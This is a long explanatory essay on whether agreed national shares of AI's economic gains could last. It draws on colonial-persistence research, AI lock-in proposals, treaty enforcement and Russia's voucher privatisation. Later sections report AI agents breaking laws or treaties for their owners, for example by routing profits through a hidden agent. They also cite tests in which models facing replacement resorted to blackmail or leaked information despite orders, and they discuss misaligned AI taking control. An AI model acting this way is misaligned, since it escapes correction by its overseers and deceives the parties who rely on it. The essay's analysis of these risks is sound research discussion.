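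In a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) found that the paper gave 36 of its 64 countries death rates from other countries. A French force in western Mali lost 49 percent of its men in a two-month yellow fever epidemic in 1878. The paper turned this into an annual rate of 2,940 deaths per 1,000 men, as if the army had kept replacing the dead. It also applied lower rates from other campaigns in western Mali to countries as far away as Angola and Uganda. Its figures for 16 Latin American countries relied on a death rate based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the rate for French soldiers in Mexico.

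The study also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who usually die of disease much more often. Poor countries with insecure property were more likely to have a campaign rate, so some of the pattern would appear even if settlers had faced the same risks everywhere. When Albouy dropped the borrowed figures and adjusted for the source of the remaining ones, the link between death rates and property rights virtually disappeared.

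Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 percent of the countries in the sample, despite plenty of information about European deaths there. They also showed that the result for the remaining countries depended heavily on Gambia, whose death rate was extremely high. When they left Gambia out or capped the highest rates, the link returned even in the smaller sample.

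Neither side has persuaded the profession. In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) surveyed 352 researchers in spring 2024, most of whom had cited one of the three articles or closely related work. Of the respondents, 51 percent leaned towards Albouy, 38 percent towards the original study, and 11 percent towards neither. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics after the survey, in October 2024. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited because of their publications replied, so critics may be overrepresented. Many more respondents agreed that institutions matter for development than that the original study had shown it.

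Even if the data on death rates were perfect, settlers could have made a colony rich through something other than its institutions. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, argue that Europeans brought their education and skills with them as well as their laws. They find that human capital is a more basic source of growth than institutions. They also argue that poor countries often escape poverty through good policies under a dictator and improve their political institutions afterwards.

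Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson, in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development*, reply that some earlier estimates put the benefit of schooling at four to five times what studies of individual workers' pay suggest. This could happen if the estimates attributed the effects of good institutions to schooling. When they used historical differences to separate the two, the effect of schooling shrank and that of institutions remained. I don't expect cross-country data to settle this, because stable governments build schools and educated citizens demand better governments.

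### Land in the Americas, Peru and India

The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff traced differences within the Americas to who first owned the land. Sugar made large slave plantations profitable in Brazil and the Caribbean, while the Spanish crown gave a few settlers control of land and native labour in Mexico and Peru. Grain suited family farms in the northern United States and Canada. By about 1900, three-quarters of rural household heads in the United States owned land, compared with 2 percent in Mexico.

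Engerman and Sokoloff argue that landowners in the unequal societies kept the vote narrow and spent little on schools. About 18 percent of the American population voted in the 1900 presidential election, compared with under 3 percent in Brazil in 1898. Around 1870, about 80 percent of Americans could read, compared with 16 percent of Brazilians. The theory fits these facts well. But the countries also differed in religion, trade, colonial rulers and much else, and there are too few of them to separate the causes.

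*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) comes closer to an experiment. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, Spain forced more than 200 native communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities just outside the mita's boundary sent nobody. Dell compares districts on either side of one stretch of the boundary in southern Peru. The two sides had similar altitudes, and just before the mita began, Spanish officials had judged their people able to pay similar taxes.

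In 2001, households inside the old boundary consumed about 25 percent less than those outside. In 2005, stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children inside it. Dell attributes much of the gap to land and roads. Spain limited large estates inside the boundary because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, estate owners had secure property and political connections, and they successfully lobbied for roads. Peru broke up the estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets.

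This is nearly the opposite of Engerman and Sokoloff's account, in which large landowners hold back public spending. Dell replies that they compare large landowners with small farmers who had secure rights, as many did in North America. Peru's small farmers had no such rights, and large landowners at least shielded people from a more exploitative state. Whether concentrated ownership harmed a region may therefore depend on the realistic alternative.

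Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer found that landlord rights granted under British rule left Indian districts at a later disadvantage. In *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (2005), they compared districts where British officials had given landlords the rights to land with districts where farmers or villages held them. After independence, the districts without landlords had crop yields about 16 percent higher and invested more in irrigation and fertiliser. Banerjee and Iyer used the date of conquest to check that the British hadn't just put landlords on worse land. Officials who took over districts between 1820 and 1856 mostly gave the rights to farmers or villages, because opinion in the colonial administration had turned against landlords.

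India abolished the landlords' rights in the 1950s, yet the gap in farming grew mainly after the mid-1960s, when new seeds benefited districts that had irrigation and fertiliser. An old institution can matter more once a new technology arrives. But Vegard Iversen, Richard Palmer-Jones and Kunal Sen argued in 2013 that Banerjee and Iyer's study had put districts in central India in the wrong group, and found no disadvantage from landlords after reclassifying them. Banerjee and Iyer defended their results in a reply.

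### Patterns that noise can produce

Neighbouring places resemble each other, which can make unrelated things look connected. Northern Italy is richer than southern Italy, so anything else that changes from north to south will seem related to income. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how badly this can mislead. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each one a "historical" number and a "modern" number. Nearby towns had similar values for each number, but neither number affected the other.

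An ordinary statistical test should find a significant link in about 5 percent of such cases, but it found one in 38 percent. In 8 percent of cases, the link was so strong that it should have appeared by chance only about once in 16,000 attempts.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 well-known persistence studies. They added controls for broad geographical patterns and allowed for similarity between neighbours. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table shows how likely a result at least as strong as the observed one would be if the historical factor had no effect.

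| | Original method | With simple geographical controls | With Conley and Kelly's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler deaths and property rights | Under 0.1% | 25% | 34% |
| Mita and household consumption | 0.1% | 32% | 19% |

These tests don't prove that the institutions had no effect. In most of them, an estimate has to be more than three times its standard error, instead of the usual two, to count as significant, so the tests could miss many real effects. Controls for geography can also remove part of a real effect if the institution followed geography, as European settlement did. Conley and Kelly accept that history's legacy could be overwhelming or trivial, and write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

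Dell's consumption result was already uncertain in her most flexible analysis, which controlled for latitude and longitude. The gap was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Her result for stunted growth is probably the stronger evidence. It used records for at least 100,000 children, and Conley and Kelly didn't retest it. However, Dell treated each district as independent of its neighbours, which Conley and Kelly consider unreliable.

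Other researchers have found similar problems with the usual methods. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) reports that many common adjustments for similarity between places leave the margin of error badly wrong. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by over half. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) found that 72 percent of significant estimates in those fields survived robustness checks, with almost no change in the typical effect. The two sets of checks were different, but persistence studies seem more fragile than economics as a whole.

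The effects may be real but small. *Persistence*, a critical review of these studies, averages the published estimates and suggests that future studies might find an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of historical difference. At that size, a place that was ahead of 84 percent of others on some historical measure would be ahead of only about 54 percent in the outcome today. Even this estimate could be too high if journals mainly published studies that found an effect.

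An average can also hide large differences between places. Bisin and Moro argue in *Late for History* that the same historical event probably had different effects in different places, so a result from southern Peru may not apply even to northern Peru. Many studies also compare only two dates centuries apart, which critics call a "compression of history", according to *On the persistence of persistence*. In between, a region could have fallen behind, caught up and fallen behind again for an unrelated reason.

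### When old advantages disappeared

Some places that were rich early later fell behind. In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson found that among countries Europeans colonised, those that were relatively rich in 1500 are relatively poor now. Since nobody measured incomes in 1500, they judged wealth by town size and population density, which put Mexico and India ahead of the land that became Canada and the United States. They argue that the reversal happened because Europeans set up more exploitative institutions where there were more people and wealth to exploit. But when Conley and Kelly tested the reversal with their full method, how urban a former colony was in 1500 no longer had a significant link to its income today. The United States clearly overtook Mexico, but it is uncertain whether such cases form a general pattern.

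New institutions can override old ones within a lifetime. North and South Korea shared centuries of history before 1945, and people in the South now earn, on average, more than twenty times as much as people in the North.

Land reform has sometimes ended old inequalities even faster. Between 1946 and 1950, under pressure from the American occupation, Japan's government bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to their tenants. Inflation made the landlords' compensation almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 percent to about 10 percent. In Taiwan, the government that limited rents and redistributed land had recently arrived from mainland China and owed local landlords little. These reforms fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of power, because the landowners had lost control of the government that could take their land.

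Wealth also became much less concentrated in rich countries during the twentieth century. The richest 1 percent owned roughly 70 percent of private wealth in Britain before the First World War and less than 20 percent by the mid-1980s. In France, the share of the richest 1 percent fell from over half to under a fifth. In the United States, it fell from over 40 percent in the late 1920s to under 25 percent in the late 1970s, but has since risen to around a third.

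Piketty attributes much of the fall in European inequality to the world wars, inflation, nationalisation and high taxes. The historian Walter Scheidel goes further and argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass violence, state collapse or plague has ever reduced inequality greatly. Sweden is a strong counterexample. It stayed out of both wars, yet the share of wealth owned by its richest 1 percent fell from about half to about a fifth. The economist Daniel Waldenström emphasises that ordinary people in Western countries acquired homes and pensions, so total wealth grew faster than the fortunes at the top. Wealth can therefore spread without a catastrophe, though this took most of a century.

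Rich families can regain their economic position after losing their property. Slaveholders in the American South lost enormous wealth when slavery ended. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found that by 1900 their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of southerners who had been equally rich but owned fewer slaves. China's Communists confiscated land and, during the Cultural Revolution, closed schools and universities to remove the old elite's advantages. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues nevertheless found that grandchildren of that elite earn about 16 percent more than other people. These grandchildren inherited neither the land nor the legal privileges, so values, skills and family connections probably explain most of the difference.

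### What a negotiated share has in common with a colonial institution

These studies are poor guides to how long a percentage in a treaty would last. Spain imposed the mita on communities that couldn't refuse, and controlled where their men worked for nearly 240 years. British officials decided who owned the land in an Indian district. A treaty that gave Malawi a small part of an AI organisation's profits wouldn't change Malawi's courts, land or labour laws, and the countries paying Malawi could stop. The seabed and satellite agreements are closer precedents, and their terms changed when members no longer needed each other.

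The historical studies are more useful for judging what could remain after the payments ended. Peru's estates disappeared, but their roads stayed useful. Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken found something similar in Java, where the Dutch forced villagers to grow sugar cane in the nineteenth century. Some of what the Dutch built helped later generations, even though they ran the system for their own profit. Areas close to the old sugar factories now have more industry, better infrastructure and more schooling than similar areas farther away.

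Under MacAskill's draft treaty, Malawi's government would receive about $430 million from every $1 trillion in profit the organisation paid out. Ten years of payments at that level would come to $4.3 billion. If the founders then cut Malawi's share to zero, Malawians could keep much of the benefit of money spent on power lines, schools and clinics, but none of the benefit of money spent on fuel subsidies. Glaeser and colleagues would presumably put schools first, while Acemoglu and colleagues would worry more about who controlled the money.

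That worry applies to any payment to governments. A small ruling group that received $430 million a year would have more to gain from staying in power and more money to do it with. Payments to millions of citizens would give many more people a reason to defend the share, but none of these studies tested whether they would succeed.

The reversals also offer less hope for reducing inequality between countries than within them. Japan could take land from its own landlords, and Sweden could tax its own rich, but no government can do either in another country. South Korea caught up without a share of richer countries' wealth, and a country that missed an early share of AI's gains would probably have to do the same. Access to the technology could therefore matter more to that country than the share it missed.

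## Could AI make agreed shares permanent, and should they be?

Every past agreement on national shares depended on people to carry it out, and later governments could renegotiate it, ignore it or stop needing it. AI systems might keep to an agreement for much longer. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could run an institution that pursued a chosen goal for at least millions of years. The goal could be to protect democracy or a religion, or to give one country 52 percent of the solar system's energy. Such a division would be locked in, meaning it would be very unlikely to change for a very long time. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anyone will or should build such an institution.

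### Storing a goal and acting on it

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) gives the full argument. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To last, an institution run by such AI would have to store its goal without errors, keep acting on it, and stop anyone from disrupting it.

Storing the agreed shares is the easiest part of making them permanent. Computers sometimes corrupt data, but they can keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

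But a treaty's text doesn't capture everything its founders meant. If two countries agreed to take half the solar system's energy each, they might later disagree about energy from a source unknown when they signed. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest storing AI minds as well as texts. These systems would first spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. In a dispute centuries later, the institution could start up a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to the Supreme Court being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

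The fresh copy would have to learn how the world had changed before it could rule, and its ruling might depend on how it learned this. The institution could brief many copies in different ways and compare their rulings. If the rulings differed, the institution could choose a safe option, such as leaving a disputed asteroid unused.

It is harder to ensure that the AI systems doing the daily work keep the same goal, because they have to learn as they go, and learning might change their goal. The institution could regularly reset them to a version it had tested, have other systems check their work, and take majority votes on important decisions. Some of these methods would be cruel if the AI systems had feelings.

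Finally, the institution would need enough power to stop others from overthrowing it. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power equal to a human brain's. At that price, assigning a separate AI to watch each person on Earth around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than five times what the world produces. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year, about 6 percent of today's output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. Even so, an institution with these abilities could enforce far more than a division of resources.

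### What could break it

The argument depends most on aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goal its designers intended. Developers don't yet know how to build it, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Finnveden and his co-authors expect the problem to be solvable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without fear of competition. If developers failed to solve it but kept building more capable AI, they think misaligned AI would probably end up in control, and no human treaty would survive that.

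Copies don't protect against a flaw they all share. A majority vote catches random errors, but if every copy misunderstood "energy" the same way, they would all give the same wrong ruling. A hacker who found one weakness could also use it to attack every copy at once. Finnveden and his co-authors describe cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could keep control.

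They also assume that no outsider is stronger than the institution. In their scenario, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A country that stayed out and developed better AI could overturn the agreed shares. An alien civilisation could too, though they expect any encounter with one to be billions of years away.

Permanence is a demanding standard. An arrangement with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of about one in 10 million. The paper argues most confidently that a civilisation on Earth could manage this, because it could halt technological progress and so avoid surprises. But halting progress would be an odd way to protect a share of AI's gains, since it would also stop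 the gains from growing.

An institution wouldn't have to be that stable at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this can continue indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity". For this to work, the risk of failure has to shrink with each stage. If every stage had a 10 percent chance of failing, the leaders would have only a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with each stage, they would have an 81 percent chance of never failing.

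Two rivals that divided resources equally would have no dominant institution to enforce the split. MacAskill thinks AI could still enforce a treaty between them if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems would obey the treaty. Verifying this would require researchers to understand the inner workings of AI much better than they do now.

A split might also last without an enforcer if defence became much easier than attack, which MacAskill suggests could happen once people settled other star systems. Each owner could then hold its territory, so the first allocation would largely determine who owned what from then on. If governments auctioned the stars, whoever was rich at the time could stay rich. The country with the best rockets would gain most if governments instead let people keep whatever they reached first.

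### Enforcing a split between rivals

Moorhouse discusses several ways for the United States and China to enforce a deal when no higher authority can punish a breach. One is to grow in step and retaliate against small violations. Suppose each country gets 5 units of income a year while the deal holds. A country that breaks it gets 8 units that year, but only 2 a year afterwards because the other retaliates. A country does better by keeping the deal if it values income a year away more than half as much as income now.

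Suppose instead that breaking the deal would let the country take all 10 units every year and leave its rival unable to retaliate. The country would then gain by breaking the deal, however patient it was. The deal would therefore last only if each side could stop the other from gaining a decisive lead, perhaps because both kept their AI systems vulnerable to sabotage. Even then, one side could gain such a lead through secret progress.

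The countries could instead agree in stages, starting with the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years. Moorhouse's precedent is the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which allowed for a review after 30 years. Its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and he thinks the option of a review may have made the treaty possible. No member called for a review, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining. But the treaty suspended rival claims to Antarctica without dividing it, and no member was becoming much more powerful from what it found there.

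If an AI deal expired after 20 years, whichever country was stronger by then could demand better terms. The expiry date could also undermine the deal much earlier. In the last year, a country could take 8 units by breaking the deal instead of 5 by keeping it, and it would have no future income from the deal to lose. If both countries expected a breach in year 20, they would have less reason to cooperate in year 19, and so on back to the start. They could avoid this only if they had good reason to expect a renewal.

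Each country could also put AI systems in charge of punishing breaches, including its own. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, a crude version of this, was designed to launch nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. AI could respond in proportion to the breach. It could even damage its own country's economy if the government broke the treaty, so that the government would have no reason to try.

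This works only if the other side can check what the AI would really do, and a secret instruction to ignore the treaty could be very hard to find. False alarms are also a problem, because a 1 percent chance of one each year means a 39 percent chance of at least one in 50 years. That might be tolerable if the penalty was a fine, but not if it was the destruction of the country's power stations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments could leave people with no way to intervene in a crisis, and could help countries engage in extortion or brinkmanship.

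Finally, the two countries could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force run by AI. Governments have never managed this with human soldiers, partly because an army strong enough to restrain great powers would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse suggests that a jointly designed AI could, in principle, be tamper-proof and have motives that both sides could check. The two countries might also merge some institutions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies.

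A joint enforcer would probably be the strongest guarantee if it worked, but a mistake in its design would be the hardest to correct. The countries would have to make it more powerful than either of them before they could be sure of its motives. They could start by giving it much less power, such as control over the electricity supply to a few large data centres.

### AI agents that would break the deal for their owners

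Whatever method the parties chose, they would need to control their own AI agents. Suppose two AI companies agree to split their profits. One of them tells its AI to make as much money as possible for the company's shareholders. The AI creates another agent, which earns money under a different name and pays the shareholders directly. The company's accounts show no extra profit, so its partner gets no share. An AI told to reduce what a company owed under a Windfall Clause could do the same.

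Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of *The Windfall Clause*, argues that nobody will trust a promise about future AI profits if AI agents would break the law for the people they work for. Human employees sometimes refuse illegal orders, tell the press or worry about prison, but an AI agent that followed only its owner's wishes would do none of these things.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, call such agents "henchmen" and extend the argument to governments. An agent might break a treaty for its government's benefit without being ordered to, and other countries couldn't tell whether the government had given the order. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove it was keeping its word. They cite experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

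O'Keefe and other researchers propose law-following AI, which would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Maas and Olasunkanmi's version would follow a particular treaty. Such AI agents could make promises to share AI's benefits easier to trust, and governments might need fewer intrusive inspections of each other's AI systems.

Using AI to make agreed shares permanent is still mostly a proposal. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI can "reflect" on a legal issue and then decide to refuse. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), researchers have barely explored how AI agents behave when they negotiate and carry out their own contracts. In tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, leading models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders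 not to.

The wording of a treaty would matter more if AI enforced it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should stick to the text of a law or follow its purpose. If a clause gave a country 5 percent of an organisation's profits, the AI would have to decide what counts as profit, which is manageable. MacAskill's draft treaty promises a "fair share" of new resources, which would leave the AI to decide for itself what was fair. Strict enforcement can also make a rule intolerable when people could live with it before. EU countries have lived with their old fishing percentages partly because they can swap quotas, and an AI treaty would need similar flexibility.

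An AI that follows the law would not necessarily stop a country from leaving a treaty. If Congress overrode a treaty with an ordinary statute, an American AI that followed domestic law would presumably obey the statute. A government that wanted to bind its successors would have to choose an AI designed to follow the treaty even when domestic law overrides it, and its successors would have good reason to call that undemocratic.

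### What early agreement can gain

The best argument for fixing shares early is that rivals can insure each other against losing only while neither knows who will win.

Moorhouse adds that early deals could be better for everyone else. If two countries kept substantial resources, people could compare different ways of running a society and perhaps move between them. Early deals might also be fairer, because countries that don't know whether they will be strong or weak have reason to choose terms they could live with either way. He compares this to the "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The comparison is weaker for smaller countries, because a country like Malawi can be fairly sure it won't be ahead, while the United States and China don't know which of them will be.

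The main argument against making shares permanent is that people would be making enormous decisions before they understood them. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which the ancient Romans locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular vision of the future. He would prefer to aim for a society that still has many options open and can choose well among them.

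Locking in a division of resources is less dangerous than locking in a moral code because it doesn't tell anyone how to live, but it does settle who gets to decide. A 50-50 split of the solar system between today's American and Chinese governments would give each of them enormous power over the people who later lived there, whatever those people thought of the two governments.

### Russia's privatisation vouchers

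Moorhouse's example of people giving up a share too early comes from Russia in the 1990s. The government divided a large part of the country's industry equally, at least on paper. From October 1992 it offered 148 million vouchers, one for each citizen, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* puts a voucher's face value at about $25, so all of them together would be worth only about $3.7 billion. Russians could exchange their vouchers for shares in their own employer, bid for shares in other companies or put them into investment funds.

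Most people had never owned a share, and high inflation was destroying their savings. Many sold their vouchers, though probably not the majority that Moorhouse claims. By mid-1994, 30 percent of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 12 percent had given them away and another 12 percent had done nothing with them, according to a poll in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization*. Moorhouse writes that people sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and that a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth.

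Even people who kept their vouchers had trouble working out what they were worth. The price approached 50,000 roubles in late March 1994 and fell to 20,000 by June 1, according to *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked* in The Moscow Times. Investment funds did not solve the problem either. About 500 of them collected 23 percent of all vouchers, but *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* finds that their total stake in the privatised companies was only about a quarter of that, or roughly 6 percent. Some unlicensed funds collapsed, and their directors disappeared with the money. In *Privatization in Russia*, Supyan blames the lack of an effective mechanism for using the vouchers.

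The vouchers were only one reason Russian wealth became so concentrated. Managers and workers gained control of many companies on favourable terms. In 1995 the government also gave a few banks stakes in valuable oil and metals companies as security for loans that it never repaid. The voucher programme had some success too, since it created a stock market and moved thousands of companies out of state ownership.

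An equal distribution of shares can become very unequal if people can sell before they know what their shares are worth, and governments could make the same mistake. A Malawian government short of money might sell the country's share under MacAskill's draft treaty for $100 million before the organisation had earned anything. If the organisation later paid out $1 trillion a year, Malawi would miss out on about $430 million a year, which would exceed the sale price within three months.

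A treaty could prevent this by banning sales, but poor countries then couldn't use their shares to raise money when they needed it most. Individuals already have some accidental protection, because in most countries with English-style common law, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. They would therefore find it hard to sell an AI dividend they only hope to receive.

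Russia was able to change course later, when its government regained control of much of the oil industry. If AI permanently enforced a division of the gains, a government couldn't correct even an obvious mistake in it.

### Expiry dates, caps and ways out

Some safeguards would keep part of the benefit of an early deal while leaving room to correct it. The simplest is an expiry date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a period such as 20 years unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, because he believed that one generation had no right to bind the next.

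Twenty years might be far too long for a law to last after advanced AI, because an economy that doubled every year would grow about a millionfold in that time. MacAskill suggests expiry could instead depend on how much computation people and machines had done, so that a law would expire sooner if change sped up. But any expiry date would give the strongest country a chance to seek a larger share.

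Limiting how much people can commit may be a better safeguard. Moorhouse suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Countries would lose less from a similar limit than they might expect. In his even race for 10,000 units, the gamble was worth only 100 guaranteed units to each country. Suppose a treaty fixed just a fifth of the resources, giving each country 1,000 units, and the winner took the rest. The gamble would then be worth 3,000 units to each, compared with 5,000 from an equal split.

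So in this example, a small guaranteed share could provide more than half of the benefit while leaving four-fifths of the resources undivided, because the first units matter far more than later ones. That share wouldn't reassure a country that mainly feared its rival's power. The undivided resources would also need protection from whoever could grab them first. MacAskill suggests temporary limits on claiming resources in space, which might take effect only when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

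A deal could also include a way to cancel it. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, and Moorhouse would allow broader grounds for cancelling deals about the distant future. The parties might agree that a future AI could void the deal if it judged that they had misunderstood the terms. But every loser would claim to have misunderstood them. The parties might address this by giving the AI only the evidence available when they signed, without telling it who had won.

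*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) summarises Moorhouse's paper. In a comment on that summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that if people could trust wiser decision-makers in the future to cancel a bad deal, they might not even need to write detailed terms. They could agree on principles and let those decision-makers work out what was fair.

Some treaties already work this way. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) discusses framework conventions for AI, in which countries first agree on general duties and later negotiate detailed rules. The ozone treaties succeeded this way, with a general convention in 1985 and specific limits on chemicals two years later. The seabed treaty shows the danger of this approach, since it promised equitable sharing but left the formula for later.

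Principles work well for resources that nobody understands yet, but poor countries would take a large risk by relying on principles alone. A treaty could set a minimum share now and use principles to decide what to add.

### A joint superintelligence, or none yet

Other commenters on Moorhouse's paper would avoid dividing resources between rivals. OscarD proposes that the United States and China build one superintelligence together and aim it at "the good". The AI could weigh American and Chinese values against each other, or reason from principles that both countries accepted. He thinks this would be better than splitting the universe into two camps, which might threaten each other or waste resources competing. A shared AI would also solve the enforcement problem, since it could make sure that both countries kept their word.

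Each government might accept a joint superintelligence because it expected careful reasoning to prove its own views right. At least one would be wrong, and would have a strong reason to interfere with the training once it realised this. Both governments would also have to give up any fixed share. If the superintelligence concluded that most resources should go to the world's poorest people, neither government could insist on its half.

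Michael Dickens replies that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a conditional version in TIME, under which countries including the United States and China would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rejects waiting for that point, because the situation might not become clearer before it is too late.

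A pause in AI development could leave more time to negotiate while the outcome was still uncertain, though it wouldn't settle who got what. It would have to stop secret progress as well as public training runs, or one country could use the time to pull ahead. It would also delay any benefits for people who are poor or ill now, and they would have little say in the decision.

### Who is absent from the bargain

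Moorhouse's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. The second part is doubtful if the signatories divide something that isn't theirs. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which most of the world's governments have joined, bars countries from claiming the moon or other celestial bodies. An American–Chinese deal to split the solar system would take away opportunities that other countries still have, even if it took nothing they own.

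Better enforcement could leave smaller countries worse off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that tools for helping AI agents cooperate could harm people outside the group, especially those less able to use them. Smaller countries now benefit when powerful countries fall out, because the rivals compete for their support. If AI held the two strongest countries to a deal, smaller countries would lose that advantage. They would have the most influence before such a system existed, while the strongest countries still needed their chips, minerals or votes. They could use that influence to ask for a reserved share that the strongest countries couldn't cut without their consent.

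Future people can't bargain. Tying payments to today's populations would stop countries from gaining by creating more citizens, but it could leave later generations with very unequal amounts. Regular votes on renewal would give those generations limited influence. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AI systems and that their designers will choose what those systems want. If such systems could vote, a government could create voters who were certain to approve its share.

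A treaty could protect future people from this by limiting who could vote on its renewal, but today's governments would have to decide whom to exclude. Leaving most resources undivided would be simpler and wouldn't require anyone to guess what future people will want, but it would help them only if the signatories didn't take or use those resources in the meantime.
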